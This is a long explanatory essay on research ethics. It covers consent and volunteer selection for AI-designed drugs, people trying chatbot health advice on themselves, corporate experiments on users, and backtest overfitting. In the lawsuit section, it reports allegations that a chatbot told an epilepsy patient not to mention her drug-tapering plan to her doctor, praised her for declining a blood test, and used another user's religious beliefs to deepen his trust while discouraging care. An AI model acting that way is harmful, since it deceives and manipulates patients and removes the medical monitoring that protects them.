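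Patients can also understand that a trial is research and still misjudge the odds. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* calls this error "therapeutic misestimation", a term from Horng and Grady. In their view, the therapeutic misconception is always an ethical problem, while how much a misestimation matters depends on its size and on the patient. For example, a violinist who badly underestimates the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips has made a serious mistake, and so has a cancer patient who expects a phase 1 drug to work, given the one-in-83 odds described earlier.

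Some evidence suggests that sponsors can explain a trial more frankly without driving volunteers away, though researchers sometimes worry that they can't. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised experiment in which explaining the trial in scientific terms reduced the misconception without significantly reducing people's willingness to join. The trials were hypothetical, so nobody was deciding about their own treatment.

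### When nobody can explain why a molecule should work

Hayes-Mota complains that chemists who review an AI system's top candidates work downstream of a "black box". In the extreme case, a model gives a molecule a high score and nobody can explain why. Informed consent to take such a drug may seem impossible.

Consent has never depended on knowing how a treatment works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without understanding them, and patients could reasonably agree because they knew what had happened to earlier patients. A volunteer can also understand that nobody knows why a drug should work. But the first volunteers have no record of earlier patients, so they have to rely on laboratory and animal results, and perhaps on how often the model's earlier choices turned out well.

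A consent form can also be misleading when doctors don't know what a drug does in the body. That knowledge lets them predict some of the drug's harms, such as infections from a drug that blocks part of the immune system. Without it, they have fewer harms to list, and a short list looks reassuring. The form should therefore state that the list is short because little is known.

Consent cannot make up for missing evidence, either. The World Medical Association requires adequate laboratory work, and animal studies where appropriate, before research on people. Researchers must also be confident that they have adequately assessed the risks. If a model's score is the only reason to expect any benefit, a committee should reject the trial before anyone is asked to consent. For rentosertib, researchers also had animal results and a biological explanation of how it might reduce scarring.

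### Whether to tell volunteers that AI designed the drug

The simplest argument for telling volunteers about AI's role is that many would want to know. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* cites a national survey in which more than 80 percent of Americans wanted to be notified whenever AI is used in their health care, whatever the level of risk. By the Belmont commission's standard, their preference matters even if experts consider the fact irrelevant. Volunteers are also doing the sponsor a favour, and someone who objects to AI companies on principle may not want to help one. That person could reasonably feel cheated on learning the truth from a newspaper.

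However, the survey asked about AI in people's own care, such as software that reads their scans. An AI system that proposed a molecule years earlier has no contact with the patient. Disclosure laws have a similar limit. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, European Union law has since August 2026 required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and Italian law requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care. Neither rule clearly covers an AI-proposed pill that chemists made and tested in the usual way.

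The main argument against disclosure is that volunteers can learn almost nothing about danger from the label "AI-designed", since companies use it loosely and no such drug has yet caused a new kind of harm. The label could needlessly frighten some people away. Others might assume that a drug designed by a computer must be better, which would add to the misestimation that already affects trials. Consent forms are also already too long. Only 14 percent of forms from trials of AI tools were both short and readable.

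Regulators arguably need the information more than volunteers do, because they can test how far to trust a model, which a volunteer cannot do from a consent form.

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* proposes a more useful test for AI in ordinary care, based partly on whether the AI changes the recommendation, introduces an uncertain risk, or would matter to a reasonable patient. In drug trials, how much volunteers learn from being told about AI depends on what it did. If it only improved a molecule aimed at a familiar target, they learn little. If it chose a target that no drug had acted on in people, or if the company skipped an animal study because of a model's prediction, volunteers have much less evidence of safety than they might assume.

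The form should describe that gap directly. It could explain that nobody has taken a drug that acts on this enzyme before, and that a computer program picked out the enzyme. This takes two sentences and tells people who care about AI what they want to know, without implying that AI is itself the danger. Because disclosure adds so little to the form, the case for it seems stronger overall, provided that the form goes beyond the label.

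### Whom researchers should ask

The Belmont commission treated fair selection as a matter of justice, which it described as who ought to receive the benefits of research and who ought to bear its burdens. In the 19th century, poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects, while the improved care went mainly to private patients. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available.

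The commission concluded that researchers should choose people for reasons connected with the problem under study, not because they are easy to find or manipulate. The company with the baldness pill broke this rule. Individual researchers must also be fair, for instance by not saving promising trials for patients they like. But even a fair researcher can contribute to an unfair pattern if her hospital serves mostly poor people. The Belmont Report therefore proposes an order of preference between groups, such as adults before children. When a study offers no treatment, researchers should normally recruit less burdened people before those in institutions.

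Under the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, researchers may include especially vulnerable groups only if the study responds to their health needs and they stand to benefit from the results. Normally, researchers must also be unable to do the study with less vulnerable people. The 2024 revision added that researchers should weigh the harm of excluding these groups too, since doctors then know less about how to treat them. These aims can conflict, because a group that takes part in few trials avoids the risks but later receives drugs that have been tested on hardly anyone like them.

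AI may make this harder to notice. Hayes-Mota notes that companies now use AI to identify the patients most likely to respond to a drug, which also determines who bears the early risk. A model trained mostly on data from people of European ancestry might select them more often simply because it predicted their responses best. They would then bear more of the risk, and other patients would get a drug with weaker evidence behind it.

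### Jonas and Harris

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in his 1969 essay *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* that people have no duty to volunteer for experiments, except in a widespread medical emergency. He thought medical progress was good, but that a society wrongs nobody by making it more slowly. Because volunteers give more than they owe, he argued, researchers should look for people who can make the study's aim their own. They should start with scientists, who understand the aim best and are freest to refuse, and be increasingly reluctant to ask people who know less or have less choice. The poor and the sick would come last, and patients would take part only in research on their own disease.

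The company's own scientists and executives would therefore take the first doses of an AI-designed drug. That has some appeal, since people who have to take the drug themselves will read the animal data carefully. A large company might even find enough healthy volunteers among its staff for a phase 1 trial.

Junior employees cannot easily refuse their boss, and scientists who believe in a drug may underrate its dangers. Phase 3 trials also need hundreds of people who have the disease. *Beyond voluntary consent (1993)* defends Jonas's claim that there is no general duty to volunteer but criticises his order of priority for choosing volunteers. His rule is more useful as a warning about whom to ask last than as a plan for recruitment.

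Harris (2005) argues in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* that people have a duty to take part in research. He reasons that we should prevent serious harm to others when we can do so without an unreasonable burden on ourselves, and that research prevents a great deal of it. He also appeals to fairness, since nearly everyone benefits from vaccines and antibiotics that earlier volunteers helped to test. In his view, someone who accepts these benefits but refuses to contribute is a free rider.

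Harris compares taking part in research to jury service, which takes up people's time for the public good and can be enforced with fines by British courts. He thinks compulsory participation could be justified in principle, though he prefers persuasion and rejects conscription for studies that are risky or onerous. His clearest cases are procedures like giving a blood sample. He also finds it offensive to limit patients to research on their own disease, as Jonas wanted, because a duty to help others is not confined to people with the same illness.

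*Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* objects that Harris's arguments establish only a general duty to help others and repay their sacrifices. People may choose how to fulfil it, so someone who works in a hospice every weekend and never joins a trial has done nothing wrong. In *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*, Iain Brassington adds that people already pay for medical progress through taxes and insurance.

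Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, reply that contributing to research through taxes can still be unfair, like paying 50p towards a £10 ride. Research also needs volunteers, and they argue that people who have paid for a lifeguard must still help a drowning swimmer if the lifeguard has wandered off. But they concede that taxes could cover a person's fair share if money alone produced enough volunteers. Money largely does this in phase 1 trials, because sponsors pay healthy people to join. The fairness argument is therefore weakest for these trials, in which people first take a new drug.

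Harris also insists that the duty is not a duty to help industry make a profit, and that sponsors must share the benefits as widely and fairly as possible. A company that appealed to his argument when testing a commercial drug would have to accept that condition.

Less persuasively, Harris suggests that a duty to take part in research would give us less reason to challenge people's consent, since courts don't ask whether jurors fully understand the role of trial by jury. But a juror who misunderstands that role risks far less than a patient who mistakes an experimental drug for standard treatment. Elsewhere in the paper, Harris himself calls fully informed consent the best protection participants have.

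### Paid volunteers

In practice, the recruitment of healthy volunteers follows neither Jonas, who would turn to educated people first, nor Harris, who would spread the burden across society. The social scientist Jill Fisher studied phase 1 clinics in the United States for *Adverse Events* (2020) and found that many volunteers were men from racial minorities with poor job prospects, who joined for the money and often went from one trial to the next. The anthropologist Roberto Abadie studied people in Philadelphia who lived largely on income from trials. In *The Professional Guinea Pig* (2010), he describes how they came to see trials as a job and gave little thought to the long-term risks of taking so many experimental drugs.

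Some critics object that paying volunteers clouds their judgment. The Belmont commission distinguished coercion, which involves a threat, from undue influence, which involves an excessive or improper reward. Harris replies that attractive pay is no more improper in research than in any other job. An offer of a million dollars for a safe and useful task might be irresistible, but it would not be coercive. He would object only in cases such as a study that no sane person would otherwise join, or an improper reward like drugs for an addict. His argument is convincing for safe studies, but it assumes minimal risk, which nobody can be sure of in a drug's first human trial.

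Another complaint is that sponsors exploit volunteers' poverty by paying them little to take risks. The obvious remedy is higher pay, but the usual remedy for undue influence is lower pay. Lower pay seems the worse choice, because it leaves poor volunteers poorer and deters everyone else. If a study takes ten nights and pays $1,000, hardly anyone with a steady job will join. At $5,000, some teachers might join during their holidays, and the risk would fall on a wider range of people.

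Higher pay also gives volunteers more reason to hide an illness or a recent trial, which endangers them and spoils the data. Registers of past volunteers, like Japan's, make a recent trial harder to hide. Sponsors can also pay for each day a volunteer completes. If they pay only at the end, someone who feels ill on the eighth day has a strong reason to stay and keep quiet about it.

### Trials in Australia and China

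According to the website AI Plus Info, the first people to take rentosertib were eight healthy volunteers in Australia, who received microdoses, amounts too small to have much effect on the body, in November 2021. The larger phase 1 trial followed in New Zealand. Australia attracts many early trials, partly because an ethics committee can clear most of them without a full review by the national regulator, and partly because the government refunds some of small companies' research costs. Neither country is poor, so the choice of location raises less concern about exploitation than about whether anyone outside the company has examined the animal data closely enough.

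Insilico then turned to patients in China. Zhavoronkov told GEN that the company chose China because it has many patients with the disease and an "extremely efficient patient enrollment process". The American trial, which planned to enrol 60 patients, was still recruiting after the slightly larger Chinese trial had produced results.

The number of patients is a good reason to run the trial in China by the Belmont commission's standard, because it is connected with the disease under study. Fast enrolment is harder to judge. It may mean that China has large specialist hospitals, in which case everyone gets an answer sooner. But patients also join quickly if they have no other treatment or think the trial is ordinary care. About half the patients in the Chinese trial were not taking either of the usual drugs. That raises no concern if they had chosen not to, but if they could not afford the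 drugs, the trial may have been the only treatment on offer. An ethics committee could find out by asking patients why they joined and what else their doctors had offered.

### Access to the drug afterwards

Participants may still need the drug when a trial ends. The World Medical Association requires sponsors and researchers to arrange in advance for them to receive any treatment "identified as beneficial and reasonably safe in the trial". The sponsor, a health service or a government can provide it. The consent form must describe the arrangement, and an ethics committee must approve any exception.

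This duty may come too late for some patients. The first patient in rentosertib's phase 3 trial will finish treatment in September 2027, but the main results are not due until October 2029. For those two years, nobody will know whether the drug is beneficial, so the duty will not clearly apply, and many people with this disease die within that time.

Sponsors can fill the gap with an extension study, in which patients who have finished the trial may take the drug while doctors keep watching for side effects. Patients who spent a year on placebo would have the most to gain. But an extension exposes more people to a drug that may turn out to be useless or, like bexotegrast, harmful, so independent experts should be able to stop the study if the safety data get worse.

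Other patients in the countries where a company runs its trials have a weaker claim. Under the 2000 version of the Declaration, which Harris quotes, any population that took part in research had to be reasonably likely to benefit from the results. The 2024 text applies this condition only to especially vulnerable groups. Chinese patients may do fairly well under either version, because a large trial in China should help Insilico win approval there. But approval does not help people who cannot pay for the drug. Before a trial begins, an ethics committee could ask the sponsor to commit to seeking approval in the country where it recruits patients and to offering the drug at a price the local health service can afford.

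## People who try a chatbot's health advice on themselves

Ethics review, informed consent and access to a drug afterwards all depend on somebody running a study. Many people now try a chatbot's health advice at home, outside any study. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

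People who change their diet or medicine because of a chatbot's answer are testing that answer on themselves, though most were probably only looking for information. In a trial, researchers would screen the idea and plan the doses beforehand, then monitor the person and follow rules for when to stop. A person at home has to do all this alone or go without it. That person bears the whole risk of injury, and other people learn nothing if nobody records what happened.

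### A man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2025 by the doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes the best-known example. Their patient, a 60-year-old man who had studied nutrition in college, had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride). According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, he found plenty of advice on eating less sodium but none on eating less chloride. He decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, so he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

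He then went to an emergency department and said his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered. His paranoia got worse over the next day, and he began hallucinating and tried to escape. Doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) gives his bromide level as 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the normal maximum of 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he went home.

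This human test was avoidable, because doctors had known for decades that long-term use of bromide can cause confusion and psychosis. Bromide was once a common ingredient of sedatives, and it caused these symptoms so often that the illness has its own name, bromism. American regulators removed several forms of bromide from over-the-counter medicines in the 1970s and 1980s, and cases became rare. The man could have learned of the danger before buying sodium bromide by searching for the effects of eating it.

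Nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told the man who replaced chloride with bromide in his food, because the doctors never saw his chat logs. When they asked an old version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors suspect that the swap makes sense in cleaning products. If so, the man may have applied a true statement about cleaning to food, and one question about his purpose could have prevented that.

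A trial would also have caught the problem earlier. The man later described insomnia, tiredness, poor coordination and constant thirst. Any of these might have led a trial doctor to measure the bromide in his blood. At home he had to interpret the symptoms himself while taking a substance that impairs judgement. Self-monitoring is least reliable for drugs that act on the brain, since the drug may first affect the person's ability to notice harm.

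Other people learned from this case only because the man became ill enough to need a hospital, recovered enough to explain what he had done, and had doctors who wrote it up. Someone who had taken less bromide and felt tired for a month would have left no record. Even this record is incomplete, because the doctors did not know what was said in the conversation. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had no routine way to learn what happened to him. A case report like this is evidence that an error can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

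In October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question and five of the most common health questions people ask AI. None repeated the bromide error, though he found that the answers left out important things. This is encouraging but a weak test of the general problem. The man's exact wording is lost, so Illingworth had to reconstruct the question. Newspapers around the world also covered the case, and newer models have probably been trained on accounts of it. A better test would use dangerous substitutions that have never been in the news.

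### The Winters and Wan lawsuits

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in 2026 concern GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 and has since withdrawn from ChatGPT. Both are at an early stage, and the accounts of what the chatbot advised come from the plaintiffs.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July. His central allegation is that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before he had a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lung's arteries by blood clots (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). Winters alleges that he asked the chatbot about dizziness and unstable blood pressure for months, and that it told him to rest at home in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes (Quartz,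 2026).

His lawyers also allege, in Tech Justice Law's press release *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, that the chatbot used his religious beliefs to deepen his trust in it and suggested that hospital care could harm him. Winters says he had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else, and that he nearly died and lost his job and his home. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026).

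The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes their complaint. Wan was taking 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, which prevents seizures. Amazon had told her it was eliminating her job, and she worried that the drug affected her speech and would hurt her in interviews. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan, starting on 16 January, to cut the dose to zero over about 25 days. They also allege that ChatGPT had advised her not to mention the plan to the doctor she saw on 29 January, and that it praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug's level.

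Wan died on or about 12 February. According to the complaint, the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, below the laboratory range of 3 to 14. An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version that is no longer available. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

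The low blood level fits the parents' account that she had nearly stopped the drug, but it can't show that stopping killed her. People with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medicine, although uncontrolled seizures make this more likely. The 25-day plan wasn't obviously too fast, since the FDA's label for lamotrigine calls for reducing the dose in steps over at least two weeks. But a gradual reduction only limits the danger of sudden withdrawal. Someone who needs the drug to prevent seizures still loses its protection when the dose reaches zero. Doctors told The New York Times that the plan was unsafe, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

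Winters's allegations concern ordinary bad advice. Doctors know how to diagnose and treat an embolism, and he says the chatbot kept him away from them. Nobody was testing a new idea, but he still bore the consequences of a wrong answer. The tapering plan is closer to a human test because it proposed doses and dates for one person, and only trying it could show how she would respond. But the drug's label already listed the plan's main danger, as with the bromide diet, where the risk was also known. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that Wan's parents consider the schedule itself unlicensed medical practice.

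The allegations about the doctor's appointment and the blood test matter most for safety. A bad plan is much less dangerous if a doctor knows about it and measures the drug level in the patient's blood. If the allegations are true, the chatbot helped remove the only monitoring Wan had.

Other users say a chatbot helped them. WBHM's *‘ChatGPT saved my life.’* describes Bethany Crystal, who woke from a nap with red spots on her legs. ChatGPT told her she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk, and doctors diagnosed a rare disorder that can cause a low platelet count. Neither her story nor the lawsuits can show whether chatbots help more people than they harm, because people tell reporters and lawyers about unusual outcomes.

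### Studies of people and chatbots

In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots helped people work out what was wrong in written medical scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models identified the right condition in 94.9 percent of scenarios when given the text directly, but participants using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), participants using the models did no better than a control group without AI.

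The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from the spring of 2024, so the results may understate what current chatbots can do. But the models were good at recognising the conditions, and the problems arose in their conversations with users, so more medical knowledge would not necessarily help. To do better, a model would need to ask for facts that users leave out and give advice that is hard to misread.

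Hua and colleagues tested this first step with models available in July 2026. They wrote four conversations that began with vague complaints and revealed the danger later. One began with vomiting blamed on food poisoning, but the patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. They ran each conversation on three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 runs, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In the vomiting case, none of the models asked about chronic illness or medicines at the start.

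Giving advice before asking questions isn't always dangerous, and many of these replies also contained warnings and questions. When patients later mentioned an unsafe plan, such as sleeping off their symptoms, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 runs. A short instruction to ask first reduced the number of runs with premature advice from 9 to 0. The same instruction would have been appropriate for the man who asked about chloride. Four invented patients are too few to give a reliable error rate, but developers could clearly change this behaviour easily.

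Chatbots can also misjudge how urgently someone needs care. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In 51.6 percent of clear emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It also recommended too much care in 64.8 percent of cases that people could have managed at home. Delayed emergency care can kill, while unnecessary visits waste patients' time and money and fill waiting rooms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that part of the measured failure comes from how researchers set up such tests. That is plausible, since a chatbot forced to choose one category may do worse than one that can ask questions.

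Results are better when a chatbot prepares people to see a doctor than when it takes the doctor's place. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an AI agent designed to help people prepare for an appointment. Clinicians rated all three similarly high for safety, and users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, so it couldn't measure whether their health improved. But when people use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment, a doctor can still catch its mistakes before the patient acts on them.

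None of these studies measures how often people harm themselves by following a chatbot's advice. Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues only imagined being ill, so wrong answers did not put their health at risk. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers randomly assign sick people to follow unchecked advice. Researchers could instead ask a large group of users what they changed because of a chatbot's advice, then check their medical records. This would expose nobody to a new risk and would also count the people who did well.

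### Diets from chatbots and a diet tested in a trial

Diets are among the easiest chatbot proposals to try, because food doesn't require a prescription. In *The Credibility of Dietary Advice Formulated by ChatGPT* (2023), Niszczota and Rybicka had the chatbot write 56 diets for imaginary people with food allergies. Most avoided the allergen, but one that was supposed to be nut-free included almond milk. They also found mistakes in portion sizes and calories. ChatGPT has changed a lot since 2023, so the error rate is out of date. The method is still useful, because a dietitian who reads a plan first can correct such mistakes before anyone follows it.

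People have to follow a diet plan, not just read it, to find out whether it improves their health. Researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel have shown how to test an algorithm's diet properly. They trained a model to predict how a person's blood sugar would respond to a given food, based partly on the bacteria in that person's gut. The training data came from 800 people, whose blood sugar they measured after thousands of meals. The researchers then checked the model's predictions on 100 new people before using it to choose anyone's diet.

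Ben-Yacov and colleagues (2021) tested the method in a longer randomised trial with 225 adults whose blood sugar was raised but not yet high enough for diabetes. Half followed a diet chosen with the algorithm, and the others followed a Mediterranean diet, which doctors already recommended. Participants wore glucose sensors and had support from dietitians. After six months, the daily time with blood sugar above a set level had fallen by about 1.3 hours on the algorithm's diet and 0.3 hours on the Mediterranean diet. A longer-term measure of blood sugar also improved more on the algorithm's diet, by 0.16 percentage points compared with 0.08.

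These gains in blood tests are modest, and nobody yet knows whether the diet prevents diabetes. Participants also knew which diet they were on. But the control group received a good diet, the sensors could reveal trouble within days, and anyone can now read the results. Someone who asks a chatbot for a diet to lower blood sugar takes a similar kind of proposal but has none of these advantages. They may feel better after a month and credit the diet, even though they have also been sleeping more or drinking less.

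### The case for experimenting on yourself

Adults may refuse medical treatment, eat badly and climb dangerous mountains, so it seems odd to forbid them to try an unusual diet. The libertarian rule described earlier is unpopular partly because it would let sponsors use willing people for worthless trials, but that objection doesn't apply when there is no sponsor. The person who chooses the risk also bears it and hopes to benefit, which is fairer than most phase 1 trials.

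Some people also have a need that medicine isn't meeting. They may have a rare disease that no company is studying, or they may have run out of treatments and not qualify under right-to-try laws. Waiting for a trial is a poor alternative for them because there may never be one.

People with type 1 diabetes are the best example of what self-experimenters can achieve. Their bodies make almost no insulin, so they must take it and keep adjusting the dose. By the early 2010s, many had a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, but no product on the market used the sensor's readings to adjust the pump automatically throughout the day. Patients and relatives wrote software to do it. In 2015, Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her collaborators released a free design called OpenAPS, which others could build and improve.

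Burnside and colleagues tested a later version in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), a randomised trial with 97 children and adults. After six months, users of the system had blood sugar in the target range for 14 percentage points more of the time, or more than three extra hours a day, than people with an ordinary pump and sensor. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The trial confirmed the usefulness of a system that patients had first built years earlier.

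They had advantages that the man who took bromide lacked. A sensor measured their blood sugar every five minutes, so a bad dose showed up quickly. The software limited how much insulin it could give, and the pump returned to its usual settings if the software failed. Users shared their code and results, so they could learn from each other's mistakes. Even so, the FDA warned in 2019 that a patient using an unauthorised system had received an overdose of insulin and needed medical help.

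Self-experiments work much less well when harm is slow or hard to notice. Someone who takes a new supplement for joint pain may improve because the pain comes and goes on its own. They can learn more by alternating the supplement with a placebo in random order, without knowing which they are taking, and recording the pain every day. But this works only if the effect appears and wears off quickly, so it can't show whether the supplement damages the liver after two years.

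Respect for people's choices also requires that they know what they are choosing. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The man who ate bromide wanted a healthier diet, so a clear warning would have served his freedom. If he had read about bromism and decided to continue, paternalism would be much harder to justify, at least until the drug began to affect his judgement.

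Other people can bear some of the risk and much of the burden. A driver who stops taking epilepsy medicine on a chatbot's advice endangers other people on the road. An insurer or a health service may pay for three weeks in hospital, and relatives may have to look after someone who is permanently injured. These burdens don't justify a general ban, since skiing and smoking impose them too, but they are a good reason for doctors to ask patients about chatbots without scolding them. A patient who expects disapproval will probably hide the experiment.

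### Why accepting terms of service is not consent to research

Under OpenAI's terms, its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and users should not rely on the output as a substitute for professional advice. According to Live Science, the company pointed to these terms when asked about the bromide case. The terms may help in a dispute over who should pay, but they do not amount to informed consent, even if every user reads them.

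Informed consent covers the known risks of a particular study, but a chatbot's general warning about mistakes doesn't explain the risks of taking bromide or epilepsy drugs. Consent forms and terms of service also protect different parties. Terms of service often limit a company's liability to its users, whereas American research rules forbid consent forms that make volunteers give up legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence.

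Studies of health chatbots can include safeguards that people lack when they try a chatbot's advice on their own. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, patients signed consent forms before using a chatbot called PreA ahead of a specialist appointment. The researchers excluded people with psychological disorders and froze the software before the first patient joined, so that everyone used the same version. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, clinicians and patients both gave written consent, although only the clinicians used the AI. A commercial chatbot may change between conversations and is open to people whom a careful trial would exclude.

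Most people who ask a chatbot about their health are not in a study, so the lack of research consent or ethics committee review isn't in itself wrong. They are still owed a reasonably safe product and an honest description of what it can do.

### When a company is doing research

American federal rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". By this definition, a company is doing research on its users if it gives them different health advice to compare what happens to them, and wants to apply the lesson to people in general. A company that gives an answer, however risky, and never looks at what follows is not doing research, and neither is one that learns of the bromide case and corrects its chatbot.

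Suppose a company's chatbot replies to users who mention stomach pain, starting with questions for half of them and with advice on home care for the other half. A week later, the company asks both groups whether they went to hospital. The company is sponsoring a test on people, even if its staff call it a product update. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a similar test that was conducted openly. Researchers randomly gave some patients of 117 physicians access to a medical chatbot and used medical records to follow what patients did after their visits.

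Studies that only ask experts to judge answers are different. The 2026 paper *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* included a study in which clinicians rated chatbot answers. Microsoft treated that study as standard product development, not research on human subjects, which seems reasonable because no patient's care depended on the ratings. The same label would be much less convincing for the stomach pain test, where a worse reply could keep someone with a burst appendix at home.

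Facebook has already stretched its terms to cover an experiment on its users. For one week in 2012, it changed how many cheerful or gloomy posts 689,003 users saw, to test whether the mood of their own posts changed. The published paper described agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal's editor expressed concern that users had not been able to opt out, but acknowledged that a private company was not obliged to follow the federal rules. Those rules mainly cover research that the government funds or conducts. The FDA has separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, and a general chatbot may fall outside both.

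In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the law professor and bioethicist Michelle Meyer defends some company experiments. She argues that people object when a company compares two practices on its users, yet accept it when a company imposes either one on everybody without testing it. Her argument holds for chatbots, because if only companies that measure outcomes need an ethics committee, a company can avoid needing one by not checking whether it has harmed anyone.

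A company's duties should depend on the risk to users. A company that compares two safe ways of wording the same advice could tell users about the comparison in general terms and let them opt out. If the difference might change whether someone takes a medicine or goes to hospital, users should agree to that particular study, an independent committee should approve it, and someone should have the power to stop it. Companies could also let injured users send in their conversations and medical records. Doctors treating another patient like the man with bromism might then be able to find out what the chatbot had told that patient.

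## Trading strategies tested with investors' money

People also ask AI systems how to invest. Unlike a diet suggested by a chatbot, a trading strategy can be tested on decades of recorded prices without risk to anyone. In this test, which traders call a backtest, software calculates what the strategy would have gained or lost over some past period. Backtesting is an easy and useful way to filter strategies, but a good result is weak evidence for a strategy that somebody chose because of that result.

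### The best of many worthless strategies

Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio. The ratio is the strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns, a measure of how much they vary. If a strategy earns 8 percent a year while government bonds pay 3 percent, and its excess returns have a standard deviation of 10 percent, its annual Sharpe ratio is 0.5.

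Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good a worthless strategy can look. Its true ratio is zero, but luck moves the measured one. With one year of data, the measured ratio roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one, so about one worthless strategy in six will show a ratio above 1. If somebody tries N independent worthless strategies and keeps the best, its expected ratio is approximately:

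**0.42 × Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × Z(1 − 1/(2.72N))**

Here Z(p) is the value that a random draw from the bell curve falls below with probability p, and the three decimals are rounded mathematical constants. For ten strategies, the two Z values are 1.28 and 1.79, and the best ratio is about 1.6. For 1,000 strategies, they are 3.09 and 3.38, and the best ratio is about 3.3. An investor would be delighted with either ratio, even though neither strategy has any value.

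A longer price history reduces the effect of luck. With y years of data, the expected best ratio is its one-year value divided by the square root of y.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best ratio, one year of data | Years of data that bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 24 |

The table is mildly encouraging about AI, because a million proposals need only about twice as much price history as a thousand. But a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1 would still look attractive. Lowering the best ratio among 1,000 worthless strategies to 0.5 would take about 42 years of prices, and markets may have changed too much for the oldest prices to be useful.

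The calculation also assumes that the strategies are independent, but an AI system's proposals may be minor variations on one idea. In an example with heavy overlap, Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices, then searched 8,800 monthly trading rules that differed in when to enter, how long to hold, when to cut a loss and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a ratio of 1.27, roughly what the formula gives for 100 independent strategies. A statistical test that ignored the search still gave less than a 1 percent chance that the rule's true ratio was below zero, even though the prices were random.

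The strategy that such a search selects may even lose money afterwards. Bailey and colleagues show that this happens when good runs in a market tend to reverse, for instance because too many investors have crowded into the same trade. The search then picks a strategy that has just had its good run.

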